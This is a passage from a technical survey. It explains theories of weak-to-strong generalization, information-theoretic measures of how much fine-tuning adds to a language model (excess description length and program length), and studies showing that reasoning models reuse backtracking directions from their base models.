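Explaining that rise requires a theory in which training changes the student's features. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) is an early attempt that analyzes a single step of training. The student already has one direction, which is hard to learn but useful for many tasks, and the teacher supplies a second, specialized direction.

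Yao and colleagues follow a longer run, for a student with only one direction to learn. A student that starts from a random direction fails at their hard tasks even with correct labels, because in a high-dimensional space it starts almost perpendicular to the right answer. Pretraining can place it close enough for the labels to pull it in. At a distance $r$ from the correct direction, the pull is at least

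$$\mu r^2 - \phi r$$

where $\mu$ measures how strongly correct labels would attract the student and $\phi$ limits the bias from the teacher's errors. The pull is certain to point the right way only while $r$ is greater than $\phi/\mu$.

This alone does not guarantee that the student beats the teacher. A student that copied the teacher exactly would fit every label, so training would not move it. If the teacher lies in the region where the inequality holds, its distance from the truth is therefore at most $\phi/\mu$. Progress is then guaranteed only until the student is within $\phi/\mu$ of the truth, and the teacher is already at least that close. The inequality can guarantee that the student beats the teacher only if the teacher lies outside that region.

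### A reward with a hidden direction for each task

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse many steps of training and a student with several abilities at once, some of which it could lose. The student learns to predict a reward. A vector $x$ of $d$ numbers represents a prompt together with a response, and the true reward is a sum over $K$ tasks:

$$r^*(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \sigma_k(\theta_k \cdot x)$$

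Each task has a hidden direction $\theta_k$, a link function $\sigma_k$ that turns the component of $x$ along that direction into a score, and a weight $\pi_k$. One task might be accuracy and another politeness. Each $\theta_k$ lies in a task subspace $V_k$ of dimension $s$, far smaller than $d$. Task 1 is the target, the one that fine-tuning is meant to bring out.

The student is a two-layer network with a separate group of neurons for each task. Each neuron has its own unit vector $w$ and responds to $w \cdot x$. Its alignment with the target is $z = w \cdot \theta_1$, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

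Pretraining has given the student the subspace $V_1$ but not the direction $\theta_1$. In the model, the target neurons therefore start in random directions that lie almost entirely inside $V_1$. A random direction in $s$ dimensions typically has an alignment of about $1/\sqrt{s}$ with any given direction. For $s = 128$ that is 0.088, compared with 0.031 in 1,024 dimensions.

The teacher is a smaller network that can do only the target task. All its neurons point almost exactly along $\theta_1$, the direction that the student lacks, so by the strict definition the student is partly taught. But the known subspace supplies most of the information needed to specify that direction. Specifying a direction in 1,024 dimensions to an alignment of 0.95 takes roughly 1,700 bits, compared with roughly 220 inside a known subspace of 128 dimensions.

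### Training on the teacher's scores

Each step of training has four parts:

1. The student generates an input $x$, which almost always lies in $V_1$. The chance that it falls outside has to be small compared with $1/\sqrt{s}$.
2. The teacher gives the input a score $r$.
3. The algorithm clips extreme scores and turns each score into a label $y = r e^r$.
4. Every neuron, in every group, takes a small step that makes its output correlate more strongly with $y$. The algorithm then rescales its direction to length one.

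Burns and colleagues instead trained their students on a fixed set of examples. Awano and Suzuki's procedure is more like reinforcement learning, where a model also produces the material it is scored on, but their student learns to predict scores rather than write better responses.

### Why the pull towards the target becomes linear

The third part of the step matters most for speed. To see why, write the link function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin

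$$t, \quad t^2 - 1, \quad t^3 - 3t, \quad t^4 - 6t^2 + 3$$

Call the polynomial of order $i$ $\mathrm{He}_i$. If the entries of $x$ are independent and normally distributed, polynomials of different orders are uncorrelated, and those of the same order satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{He}_i(\theta_1 \cdot x)\,\mathrm{He}_i(w \cdot x)\right] = i!\, z^i$$

A training step follows the slope of this correlation, which is proportional to $z^{i-1}$. While $z$ is small, the slope is largest for the lowest-order term in the link function, whose order $p$ is called the information exponent. If the link function is $\mathrm{He}_4$, then $p = 4$ and the slope is proportional to $z^3$. At a starting alignment of 0.088, $z^3$ is only about 0.0007, so a neuron hardly moves at first.

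The transformed label contains higher powers of the score:

$$r e^r = r + r^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} r^3 + \dots$$

Squaring $\mathrm{He}_4$ produces a sum that includes $96\,\mathrm{He}_2$, so the new labels have a component of order 2, whose pull is proportional to $z$ itself. Inputs with high labels are now more spread out along $\theta_1$ than along other directions, and this spread is much easier to detect than the original fourth-order pattern.

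With learning rate $\eta$ and a constant $c$, the alignment changes at each step roughly as follows:

$$\text{raw labels: } z \to z + \eta c z^3 \qquad\qquad \text{transformed labels: } z \to (1 + \eta c)\,z$$

The second rule gives exponential growth. If these approximations held until the neuron reached the target, a neuron starting at 0.088 would take about $2.4/(\eta c)$ steps with transformed labels and about $64/(\eta c)$ with raw ones. Without the subspace, a neuron starting at 0.031 would take about $512/(\eta c)$ steps with raw labels. Raw labels also require a much smaller learning rate because of noise, which widens the difference.

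### Three stages of training

For each target neuron, the proof tracks the alignment $z$ and the squared length of the neuron's component outside $V_1$. That squared length must stay small, because otherwise it slows the growth of $z$.

In the first stage, the alignment grows exponentially from about $1/\sqrt{s}$ until it is no longer tiny. The part outside $V_1$ also grows, but more slowly, so it never catches up. The second stage brings the alignment close to 1. In the third stage, the algorithm lowers the learning rate, so the part outside $V_1$ shrinks exponentially and the alignment settles within a small error of 1. A fixed share of the target neurons reach this point, namely those that start with enough alignment and have suitable activation functions.

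The whole process takes about $s^{3/2}$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, to reach a final error of about $1/\sqrt{s}$. If every input lay exactly in $V_1$, the standard result would be about $s$ samples. The proof needs more because the rare inputs outside $V_1$ can each push a neuron far sideways. To limit these pushes, it uses a learning rate of about $s^{-3/2}$ instead of $s^{-1}$, so training takes correspondingly more steps.

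### Where the saving comes from

Awano and Suzuki compare the $s^{3/2}$ samples with $d^{p-1}$ for ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In their version of SFT, inputs come from the whole space and labels are the correct scores for the target task, with noise but no transformation. But the $d^{p-1}$ figure is for a network whose neurons start in random directions in the whole space. For SFT on the same pretrained student, their appendix gives a lower figure, $d^{p/2} s^{(p-2)/2}$.

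The table separates the effects of the ingredients, using the sizes from the paper's simulation ($d = 1{,}024$, $s = 128$, $p = 4$) and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The third row, which is not in the paper, applies the standard result for $d$ dimensions to a space of $s$ dimensions.

| Neurons start in | Inputs come from | Labels | Samples | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole space | Whole space | Raw | $d^{p-1}$ | 1.1 billion |
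| Subspace | Whole space | Raw | $d^{p/2}s^{(p-2)/2}$ | 134 million |
| Subspace | Subspace | Raw | $s^{p-1}$ | 2.1 million |
| Whole space | Whole space | Transformed | $d$ | 1,024 |
| Subspace | Almost always subspace | Transformed | $s^{3/2}$ | 1,448 |

In this example, starting in the right subspace reduces the number of samples by a factor of only eight. Drawing inputs from the subspace reduces it much more, and transforming the labels reduces it the most. With transformed labels, the subspace helps only if $s^{3/2} < d$, or equivalently $s < d^{2/3}$. For $d = 1{,}024$ the limit is about 102, so a 128-dimensional subspace gives no reduction beyond that from the transformation alone.

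This condition matters because the paper's strongest claim is that the student can beat a known lower bound. Any method that draws its inputs evenly from the whole space needs at least about $d$ samples to find the direction, whatever it does to the labels. A student that generates inputs inside a small enough subspace can need fewer. For example, if $d$ is one million and the subspace dimension $s$ is 1,000, $s^{3/2}$ is about 32,000. Here the knowledge from pretraining helps mainly by determining which inputs the student generates.

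### Which features survive

Fine-tuning on one task can destroy the features of another. The teacher's scores for the target task affect every neuron, including those already aligned with a different task's direction. Awano and Suzuki prove that their procedure leaves these off-target neurons nearly unchanged under certain conditions, and that SFT can overwrite them.

Suppose there are two tasks with equal weights, and their directions have an alignment of 0.3. An off-target neuron that points along $\theta_2$ then starts with an alignment of 0.3 with $\theta_1$, well ahead of a target neuron at 0.088. Suppose also that there are eight times as many off-target neurons. Because the student averages over each group, each off-target neuron feels only an eighth of the pull. The simplified rules for raw and transformed labels give the time each neuron would take to reach $\theta_1$, in units of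 $1/(\eta c)$:

| | Target neuron | Off-target neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Raw labels, pull proportional to $z^3$ | 64 | 40 |
| Transformed labels, pull proportional to $z$ | 2.4 | 9.6 |

With raw labels, the off-target neuron's head start outweighs its weaker pull, because its alignment is 3.4 times as large and $z^3$ is therefore about 39 times as large. It becomes a second copy of the target feature before the real target neurons have learned anything. With transformed labels, the head start matters much less, and the target neurons finish learning while the off-target ones have barely moved. Training still has to stop in time, because the off-target neurons would eventually follow. This is a reason for early stopping besides the one Burns and colleagues observed.

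The formal result bounds how much alignment an off-target neuron can lose with its own direction. Up to logarithmic factors, the loss is at most

$$\|w_{V_1}\|^2 + \varepsilon + \frac{\chi}{\sqrt{s}}$$

Here $w_{V_1}$ is the part of the neuron initially in the target's subspace, $\varepsilon$ is the final error on the target, and $\chi$ is the relative strength of the pull (1/8 in the example). The guarantee requires $\chi$ to be small, so each of the other tasks needs more neurons than the target, a smaller weight in the reward, or both. The guarantee is also weaker for tasks whose neurons lie largely inside $V_1$, because almost all the inputs come from $V_1$.

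For SFT, the theorem covers off-target neurons whose initial alignment with $\theta_1$ is above a threshold of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}\left(\frac{1}{\chi}\right)^{1/(p-2)}$$

In the example the threshold is about 0.25, ignoring constants, so the neuron at 0.3 is at risk. Two unrelated tasks would normally fall below the threshold, so forgetting threatens abilities that resemble the target, such as honesty about facts when the target is honesty about uncertainty. A fixed share of the neurons in such a group lose their direction, and the teacher's scores contain no information that could restore it.

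### The simulation

Awano and Suzuki checked these results on 1,024-dimensional artificial data, with 128-dimensional subspaces and two tasks whose directions had an alignment of 0.3. The student had 64 target neurons and 512 off-target neurons, and the link functions were $\mathrm{He}_4$.

With the weak teacher, training ran for 10,000 steps. Target neurons with suitable activation functions and a starting alignment of at least 0.088 reached an alignment of about 0.95 with $\theta_1$. The off-target neurons kept an alignment of about 1.0 with their own direction. This worked even though 10% of the inputs fell outside $V_1$ and the theory requires a share well below $1/\sqrt{s}$, which is 8.8% here.

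After 20 million steps of SFT, the target neurons had still not converged, which is consistent with the predicted 134 million samples. By then, the off-target neurons had reached an alignment of about 0.8 with $\theta_1$. Since $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are about 73 degrees apart, their alignment with their own direction, $\theta_2$, could be at most 0.81, so they had lost at least about 19% of it.

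The simulation is good evidence that the two procedures behave as the proofs predict, including that SFT damages related features first. It cannot test the claim about beating the lower bound of order $d$, because its subspace is larger than the limit of about 102 dimensions. Its teacher was a three-neuron network with the true parameters plus a little noise, rather than a trained network.

### How far the proof reaches

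The proof assumes that the task subspaces exist rather than deriving them from pretraining. As evidence for them, Awano and Suzuki cite the work that steered models along directions for 512 concepts. But those experiments found usable directions, whereas the proof concerns a model that has narrowed a concept to a subspace but not yet to a single direction. Nobody has shown that language models hold many concepts in this partly learned form.

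The direction also has to lie entirely inside its subspace. If $\theta_1$ had a component of 0.8 inside $V_1$ and 0.6 outside it, the student could learn only the first part from inputs in $V_1$, and its alignment would stop at about 0.8. A fixed representation has the same limit when a task needs signal from outside it.

In Awano and Suzuki's result, the student "surpasses" the teacher only by keeping its other abilities, which the specialized teacher never had. Its error on the target direction cannot fall below the teacher's. The result therefore does not cover what Burns and colleagues observed, which was students beating their teachers on the teachers' own task. The averaging of random errors in *Discrepancies are Virtue* explains some of that improvement.

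Their comparison with SFT doesn't show that weak labels are better than correct ones either. If SFT used inputs generated by the student and transformed the labels in the same way, it would be the same algorithm with a perfect teacher, and it should do at least as well. Awano and Suzuki reply that SFT works from a fixed dataset, while a teacher model can score any input the student produces. This is a practical advantage, but people can also score a model's outputs, as in training from human feedback. The teacher also has to learn the direction, and training it by the paper's method, which gives it the subspace too, takes about as many samples as SFT on the student (134 million in the example). Weak supervision therefore saves samples only for someone who already has the teacher.

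The link function has to be even, so it gives the same score to $t$ and $-t$. Such a reward can favour texts that are neither very positive nor very negative, but it cannot favour positive texts over negative ones, which excludes most rewards anyone would want to train on. The restriction protects the other tasks, because without it the transformed labels would generally have a component of order 1. The effect of that component does not weaken as $z$ gets smaller, so it would pull every off-target neuron towards $\theta_1$ from the first step. However, rewards that simply increase along a direction are easy to learn without any transformation, because their information exponent is 1.

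The proof covers only the first layer of the network. The second layer combines the neurons' outputs into a reward. Fitting it to the teacher's scores by ordinary regression would drive the off-target neurons' coefficients towards zero, because those scores contain no signal for the other tasks. The first layer would still contain the features for those tasks, but the student would no longer use them. Awano and Suzuki suggest penalizing changes to the second layer, much as reinforcement learning penalizes movement away from the base model, but they have not analysed whether this works.

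## Measuring in bits what fine-tuning adds

The number of trained parameters only loosely limits how much information fine-tuning adds. In early 2026, two groups proposed ways to measure that information in bits. One group adds up what a model learns from its training examples, and the other looks for the shortest program that adapts the model to a task.

### Prediction loss as code length

Any model that predicts text can also compress it. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the answer to a question, and both have the same model. If the model gives that answer a probability of $p$, Alice can use arithmetic coding to send it in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. An answer with a probability of 1/4 takes 2 bits, and one the model is almost sure of takes almost none. This code length is the ordinary training loss, expressed in bits.

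Now suppose Alice has $n$ questions with answers and Bob has only the questions. They can use prequential (predictive sequential) coding, which goes back to work by Dawid in 1984:

1. Alice encodes the first answer with the base model and sends it.
2. Alice and Bob each train their copy of the model on that example, with the same settings, so the copies stay identical.
3. Alice encodes the next answer with the updated model, and they continue until Bob has all the answers.

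Bob ends up with the fine-tuned model, although Alice never sends any weights. The message's length is the sum of the model's losses on the examples, each measured before the model trains on that example.

Part of the message is of no use for new questions. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract the bits that the final model would still need to encode $n$ new answers, and they call the remainder excess description length (EDL):

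$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ are the weights just before the model trains on example $i$, $\ell$ is the loss on that example, and $\theta^*$ are the final weights. Suppose four examples have losses of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the final model's average loss on test questions is 0.4 bits. The message takes 4 bits and four new answers would take 1.6 bits, so the EDL is the difference, 2.4 bits. Further passes through the same data don't lengthen the message, but they can change the test loss. If they lowered it to 0.2 bits, the EDL would be 3.2 bits.

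Two models can improve by the same amount and have very different EDLs. Suppose both train on four examples, starting at 2 bits per answer and ending at 0.4. The first drops to 0.4 after one example, so its losses are 2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and its EDL is $3.2 - 1.6 = 1.6$ bits. The second stays at 2 throughout the first pass and improves only on later passes, so its EDL is $8 - 1.6 = 6.4$ bits. A model that already has an ability should behave more like the first.

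Dividing the definition by $n$ and averaging over possible training sets gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{EDL}]}{n} = \bar{L} - \mathbb{E}[L(\theta^*)]$$

where $\bar{L}$ is the model's average expected loss on new questions during the first pass. If no step of training makes the model worse on new questions, on average, then $\bar{L}$ is at least as large as the final loss and the expected EDL cannot be negative. Overfitting breaks this condition. If the four-example model ended with a test loss of 1.2 bits, its EDL would be −0.8.

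An older measure, surplus description length, subtracts the lowest loss any setting of the weights could achieve, which researchers rarely know. EDL subtracts the loss the final model did achieve, so it is smaller by $n$ times the difference between the two losses. As the final model approaches the best possible one, the difference per example shrinks to zero, but the total difference can still grow. If the difference per example shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, for instance, the total grows as $\sqrt{n}$.

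### Random labels and memorized bits

Donoway and colleagues use toy models to show what EDL measures. In the simplest, the labels are random. Suppose each of 1,000 questions has one of eight labels, and the model starts by assigning each label equal probability. It needs 3 bits per label, or 3,000 in total. Memorizing these labels doesn't help with new questions, so the final model would also need 3,000 bits for 1,000 new labels, and the EDL is zero. If training also makes the model confident in wrong guesses about new questions, the EDL falls below zero.

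A model can still store a lot of such data. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters on random sequences of 64 tokens, each carrying 704 bits, and measured how many bits the trained model saved when encoding them. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, the adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, while full fine-tuning stored 3.95. *How much can language models memorize?* reports a similar figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, for GPT-style models. Almost none of these bits would count towards EDL, because learning one random sequence doesn't help the model predict the next.

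Memorization also doesn't depend on what the model already knows. After the team made both networks' output scale trainable, an adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on a network with random weights and 2.96 on a pretrained one. EDL, by contrast, depends heavily on prior knowledge.

### Selecting a rule or learning every case

The earlier puzzle with eight symbols in a circle shows how much prior knowledge matters. Both models start with a loss of 3 bits, but model A only has to select one of its rules, while model B has to learn the answer for each symbol separately. If the training and test questions come at random from the same eight symbols, their expected EDLs are as follows:

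| Training examples | Model A, total | Model A, per example | Model B, total | Model B, per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.00 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.9 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 0.99 |
| 32 | 3 | 0.09 | 22.3 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 3 | 0.05 | 24.0 | 0.37 |

Model A absorbs 3 bits from its first example and nothing afterwards, so its EDL per example falls from the start. Model B absorbs 24 bits in total, 3 for each symbol. Its EDL per example rises at first, because each new answer it learns makes more of the test questions predictable. Donoway and colleagues treat the steady fall as the signature of elicitation and the early rise as the signature of teaching. Researchers have to include very small training sets to see the rise, because both curves fall from 12 examples onwards.

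Donoway and colleagues call Model A's case hypothesis collapse, but their formal statement of it is narrower than their description. It assumes that exactly one of $m$ hypotheses predicts the observed label, and that each of the $k$ possible labels is predicted by the same number of hypotheses, $m/k$. Together, these assumptions imply that $m/k = 1$, so there are as many labels as hypotheses, as in the puzzle. The label then carries all $\log_2 m$ bits, so the result does not show that a simple label can select among many rules.

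A single yes-or-no label can pick out one of many rules only by luck. Suppose one of eight equally likely rules predicts "yes" and the other seven predict "no". A "yes" label provides 3 bits and leaves a single rule, but it occurs only one time in eight, and on average the label provides 0.54 bits. Selecting one of a million equally likely rules would take about 20 yes-or-no labels on average, even with ideal questions. One example can narrow the choice further when its answer is a long text, which may carry hundreds of bits.

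Model B's case is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect a full set. With $K$ concepts, each worth $\Delta$ bits, the expected EDL after $n$ examples is about

$$K\Delta\left[1 - \left(1 + \frac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right]$$

Donoway and colleagues say that EDL grows fastest near $K \ln K$ examples, when the last concepts appear. But by their formula, total EDL grows fastest at $n = K$, when about 63% of the concepts have appeared, and EDL per example peaks at about $n = 1.8K$.

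The random three-digit codes for 200 countries fit this formula, with $K = 200$ and $\Delta \approx 10$. The EDL approaches 2,000 bits if the test covers the same 200 countries but is zero if it covers other countries, although the model has stored the same codes in both cases. "Generalizable" therefore only means useful on the chosen test questions, and a lookup table can meet that definition.

### Rare questions and answer formats

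Because EDL relies on an average over test questions, it gives little weight to rare ones. A rule that saves 5 bits on 1% of questions saves an average of 0.05 bits per question over the whole test. Fine-tuning could therefore give a model a dangerous skill in one narrow field and barely change its EDL on a broad test.

The format of the answers causes a different problem. Suppose the model loses 4 bits per answer because it doesn't know the expected format and 2 bits because it lacks the ability. Training removes the first loss at a steady rate over 10 examples and the second over 1,000. EDL per example, calculated from its definition, is then about 2.0 bits after 10 examples, 0.3 after 100 and 1.0 after 1,000. A researcher who stopped at 100 examples would see only the fall from 2.0 to 0.3 and might conclude that the model already had the ability. To avoid this, Donoway and colleagues recommend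 scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

### Elicitation and teaching in language models

*Bits That Count* applies EDL to several families of language models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. Donoway and colleagues preview what appear to be the same experiments, using Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. As the amount of data increased, EDL per token fell steadily when the ability was being elicited but rose at first when it was being taught.

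To test whether prior knowledge causes the difference, the researchers first taught the model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, and then measured how much information it needed for the target task. Comparing different tasks can't establish the cause, because a task that a model doesn't know may also be harder. After the model learned the skill, the pattern changed from teaching to elicitation, and the amount of information required fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is good evidence that prior knowledge causes the difference. The effect may be smaller for ordinary latent knowledge, since a skill that a model has just practised may be easier to bring out than one it picked up in passing during pretraining.

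When the researchers shuffled the labels as a control, EDL fell to nearly zero, so a long training run does not by itself produce a high EDL. The control does not help distinguish elicitation from teaching, because shuffling removes the pattern that both would need.

The experiments also produced a rule for when LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning. Performance dropped once the EDL exceeded about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter in elicitation, and about 1 bit or more per parameter in teaching. An adapter with 10,000 parameters would start to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 100 to 1,000 bits in elicitation and at about 10,000 bits or more in teaching. To use the rule, a developer first has to know which kind of learning the task involves.

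Adapters surprisingly reach their limit at fewer bits in elicitation than in teaching, and Donoway and colleagues leave the reason open. The memorization results suggest a partial answer. In teaching, the limit is close to the 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured, so the adapter may be running out of storage. In elicitation, the limit is 20 to 340 times lower, so storage is unlikely to be the problem. The adapter may instead have too few adjustable directions to reach the right setting of the weights, which is the same geometric constraint that intrinsic dimension measures. If so, the number of parameters needed for elicitation is a poor guide to the number of bits. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* needed thousands of parameters to recover most of the gap, but those parameters may have held only tens or hundreds of useful bits.

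Donoway and colleagues define EDL only for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Tan and colleagues made a related comparison between SFT and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. At the same accuracy on three-digit addition, SFT stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples as GRPO did.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model already has is older than EDL. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues turned a pretrained model into a strong instruction follower with only 1,000 examples. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that models learn nearly all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches them which style of answer to give.

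Critics took the hypothesis to mean that performance should stop improving after a few examples. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) argued that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training. Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed counting knowledge as superficial only if training the model's last layer alone is enough to bring it out, and mathematical reasoning did not meet this narrower test.

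Part of this disagreement comes from the undefined words "knowledge" and "abilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with the length of a program. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \left\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P \text{ with access to } \theta) \ge \delta\right\}$$

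Without access to the model, the shortest program has length $C(T_\delta)$. The model's information about the task is the difference, $C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$. The hypothesis is that many tasks that otherwise need a long program need only a short one when the program can use a pretrained model.

Including the target score answers the first criticism, because a short program may reach 70% even if 90% requires a very long one. Chen and colleagues' test counts only what the last layer can bring out. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason for this restriction, and in their experiments, training that layer alone gave long programs with low scores.

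No method can compute the shortest program in general, but any program that works gives an upper limit on its length. The team built three kinds, all in Python:

- **Prompts:** the program holds a compressed prompt and adds it to every question.
- **Training data:** the program holds compressed examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering.
- **Adapters:** the program holds the trained weights of a LoRA.

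The length includes the script and everything stored with it, but not the Python libraries. Prompts usually gave the best results among the shortest programs, training data among medium-sized ones and adapters among the longest. *LIMA*'s small dataset and the small adapters of later work are therefore two ways to find short programs, and their sizes can be compared on the same scale.

### From bytes to gigabytes

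The experiments used the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo3. Before adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K math problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 to 72.2%. If this program used a prompt, as the shortest ones generally did, 3,704 of those bits were the script for running the prompt and only about 650 were the prompt itself.

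The same model reached 78.4% with 151 kilobytes, and much longer programs did not do substantially better. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that a few kilobytes are often enough to adapt a pretrained model.

Reaching the best score available from a pretrained model took far more. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 needed about 0.6 megabytes on GSM8K and 3 megabytes on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as "do not use commas". SmolLM3 needed about 6.2 gigabytes on GSM8K.

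A 6-gigabyte program for SmolLM3 seems to contain a complete fine-tuned copy of the model, since storing all 3 billion weights at 16 bits each takes about that much space. The shortest program is almost certainly far smaller. The compressed training set for GSM8K takes only about 30 million bits, or 4 megabytes, and a program with that data and the exact training recipe could rebuild the same copy. This puts the upper limit on the shortest program's size near 4 megabytes.

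After post-training (the developers' own fine-tuning with SFT and in some cases RL), programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) hardly improved the models' scores. The paper rounds this to less than a kilobyte and describes post-training as making what the model learned in pretraining easier to reach.

These results do not establish that description, because the program can use everything in the post-trained weights without adding to its own length. If post-training had taught the model mathematics from scratch, the program would have become just as short. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that the models' post-training included training examples for both GSM8K and IFEval, which could partly explain the effect. The pretrained checkpoints also came from the end of the first training stage. SmolLM3 was then trained on 3.2 trillion more tokens of general data before post-training,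 so some of the change may come from that additional training.

The highest scores are the hardest to attribute to abilities the pretrained model already had. SmolLM3 reached 82.8% on GSM8K after post-training, while no program brought its pretrained version above 58.4%. Longer or better programs might close that gap, or post-training might have added abilities that the pretrained model lacked.

### What the two measures count

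The programs that store training data compress each batch with the current model before training on it, just as Alice does to encode her answers. Their length is therefore the first term of EDL plus the bits needed for the questions, which Bob already had, and for the script. In the example with four answers, the program would need 4 bits for the answers, while the EDL is 2.4 bits, because EDL leaves out what the final model still cannot predict.

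EDL describes one training run, and the settings of that run can change it greatly. If all four examples were in a single batch, the model would encode every answer before its first update. At 2 bits each, the message would take 8 bits, and with the same final loss the EDL would be 6.4 bits instead of 2.4. A low learning rate has a similar effect, so a poorly tuned run can make elicitation look like teaching. The opposite error is also possible, because a run that learns nothing has an EDL of zero, the same as a model that could already do the task perfectly.

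Program length depends on how well the researchers search, and a better search can only make it shorter. For instance, TinyLoRA's 13-parameter updates take up 208 bits, but the researchers tried only larger kinds of adapter. They also tried combining stored data with a few trained numbers and found no shorter programs, which could mean either that the existing programs are close to the shortest possible or that this combination works poorly. Program length doesn't include the work of finding the program, so when an adapter is trained on 395,000 math examples, only the finished adapter counts.

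A small number of bits does not by itself indicate elicitation under either measure. A program for the 200 country codes needs about 2,000 bits plus a script, roughly as much as the program that raised Olmo3 to 72.2% on GSM8K. But the table of codes takes about 2,000 bits with or without a language model, while a program that solves math problems without one would presumably be enormous. The definition of what a model knows therefore subtracts the program's length with the model from its length without it.

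Researchers cannot yet measure that difference because nobody knows how to find the shortest program that works without a model. As a partial substitute, Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran the same methods on models with random weights. With random weights, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. It reached 26.6% on IFEval, probably because even meaningless text can satisfy some instructions, such as avoiding commas. The causal test of EDL addresses the same problem more directly by giving a model the relevant skill and measuring the change.

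The two measures also suit different questions about misuse. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose using theirs, program length, to judge the release of a model's weights, since a model that holds little information about a dangerous task would not make that task much easier. Program length is the relevant measure when someone has already found a prompt or adapter and can share it as a small file. Producing the first one requires suitable training data, and EDL comes closer to measuring how much information that data must supply.

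## Reasoning training and the reuse of base-model directions

Counting bits measures how much fine-tuning adds to a model, but not how the addition works inside the network. Reasoning models, which write long worked solutions before they answer, are useful for studying this mechanism. Developers make them either by RL on problems with checkable answers or by distillation, which is SFT on a stronger reasoning model's solutions. Both kinds have habits that are rare in base models, such as dropping an approach halfway and trying another.

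### A backtracking direction in the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied this habit, called backtracking, in a distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B. They worked as follows:

1. The reasoning model answered 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the places where it backtracked.
2. The team ran the same text through the base model and the reasoning model and recorded both models' activations at layer 10.
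3. For each model, they averaged the activations from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack and subtracted the average over all the sampled positions.
4. They added each of the two vectors to each model as it wrote, and counted the words "wait" and "hmm".

The base model's vector made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as the reasoning model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. Vectors for other kinds of reasoning steps had much less effect, although random noise also produced some extra "waits". The base model's vector does not directly raise the score of "wait" or "but" in the final layer, so it must work through the layers in between.

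The two vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.74, far above the level for random directions. But the two networks have similar weights and process the same text, so their vectors for almost any concept would probably be similar. The steering result is better evidence of reuse because it shows that the reasoning model responds to a direction the base model already had.

Fine-tuning therefore gave the model a new use for a representation it already had. In the simplest picture, fine-tuning adds a rank-one update $ab^\top$, where $b$ is the existing direction and $a$ is a direction that leads to "Wait". The base model already computes the component along $b$, but its later layers don't use it to produce backtracking. This link may take few bits to specify, but the model still had to learn it from the training data, which in this case was another model's written reasoning.

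Nobody knows what the direction represents. It could be doubt about the last step or the end of a line of thought. It is active through much of the text and predicts backtracking poorly, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several triggers for backtracking. They tested only one pair of models, and the base model was reading solutions that the reasoning model had written. The base model can detect whatever the direction represents in that text, but the same situation may seldom arise in text it writes itself.

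### Rebuilding a reasoning model from a few vectors

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the whole difference between a base model and a reasoning model from a few parts, an approach they call constructive model diffing.

They first sorted the reasoning model's sentences by kind. To do this, they averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs each average from a few directions on a short list. The lists had 5 to 15 directions, each for a recognizable kind of step, such as a numerical calculation.

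Next, they trained one steering vector for each kind of step in the base model. They fed the reasoning model's solutions to the base model and found the tokens where the two models' predictions differed. They used the reasoning model's activation at each of these tokens to identify the kind of step, then adjusted the matching vector so that the base model, with the vector added, would predict the reasoning model's next token. A small extra network learned how strongly to add the vector.

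The finished hybrid runs both models on the same text and writes the next token when their predictions match. When they differ, the reasoning model's activation selects one of the vectors, and the base model, with that vector added, chooses the token.

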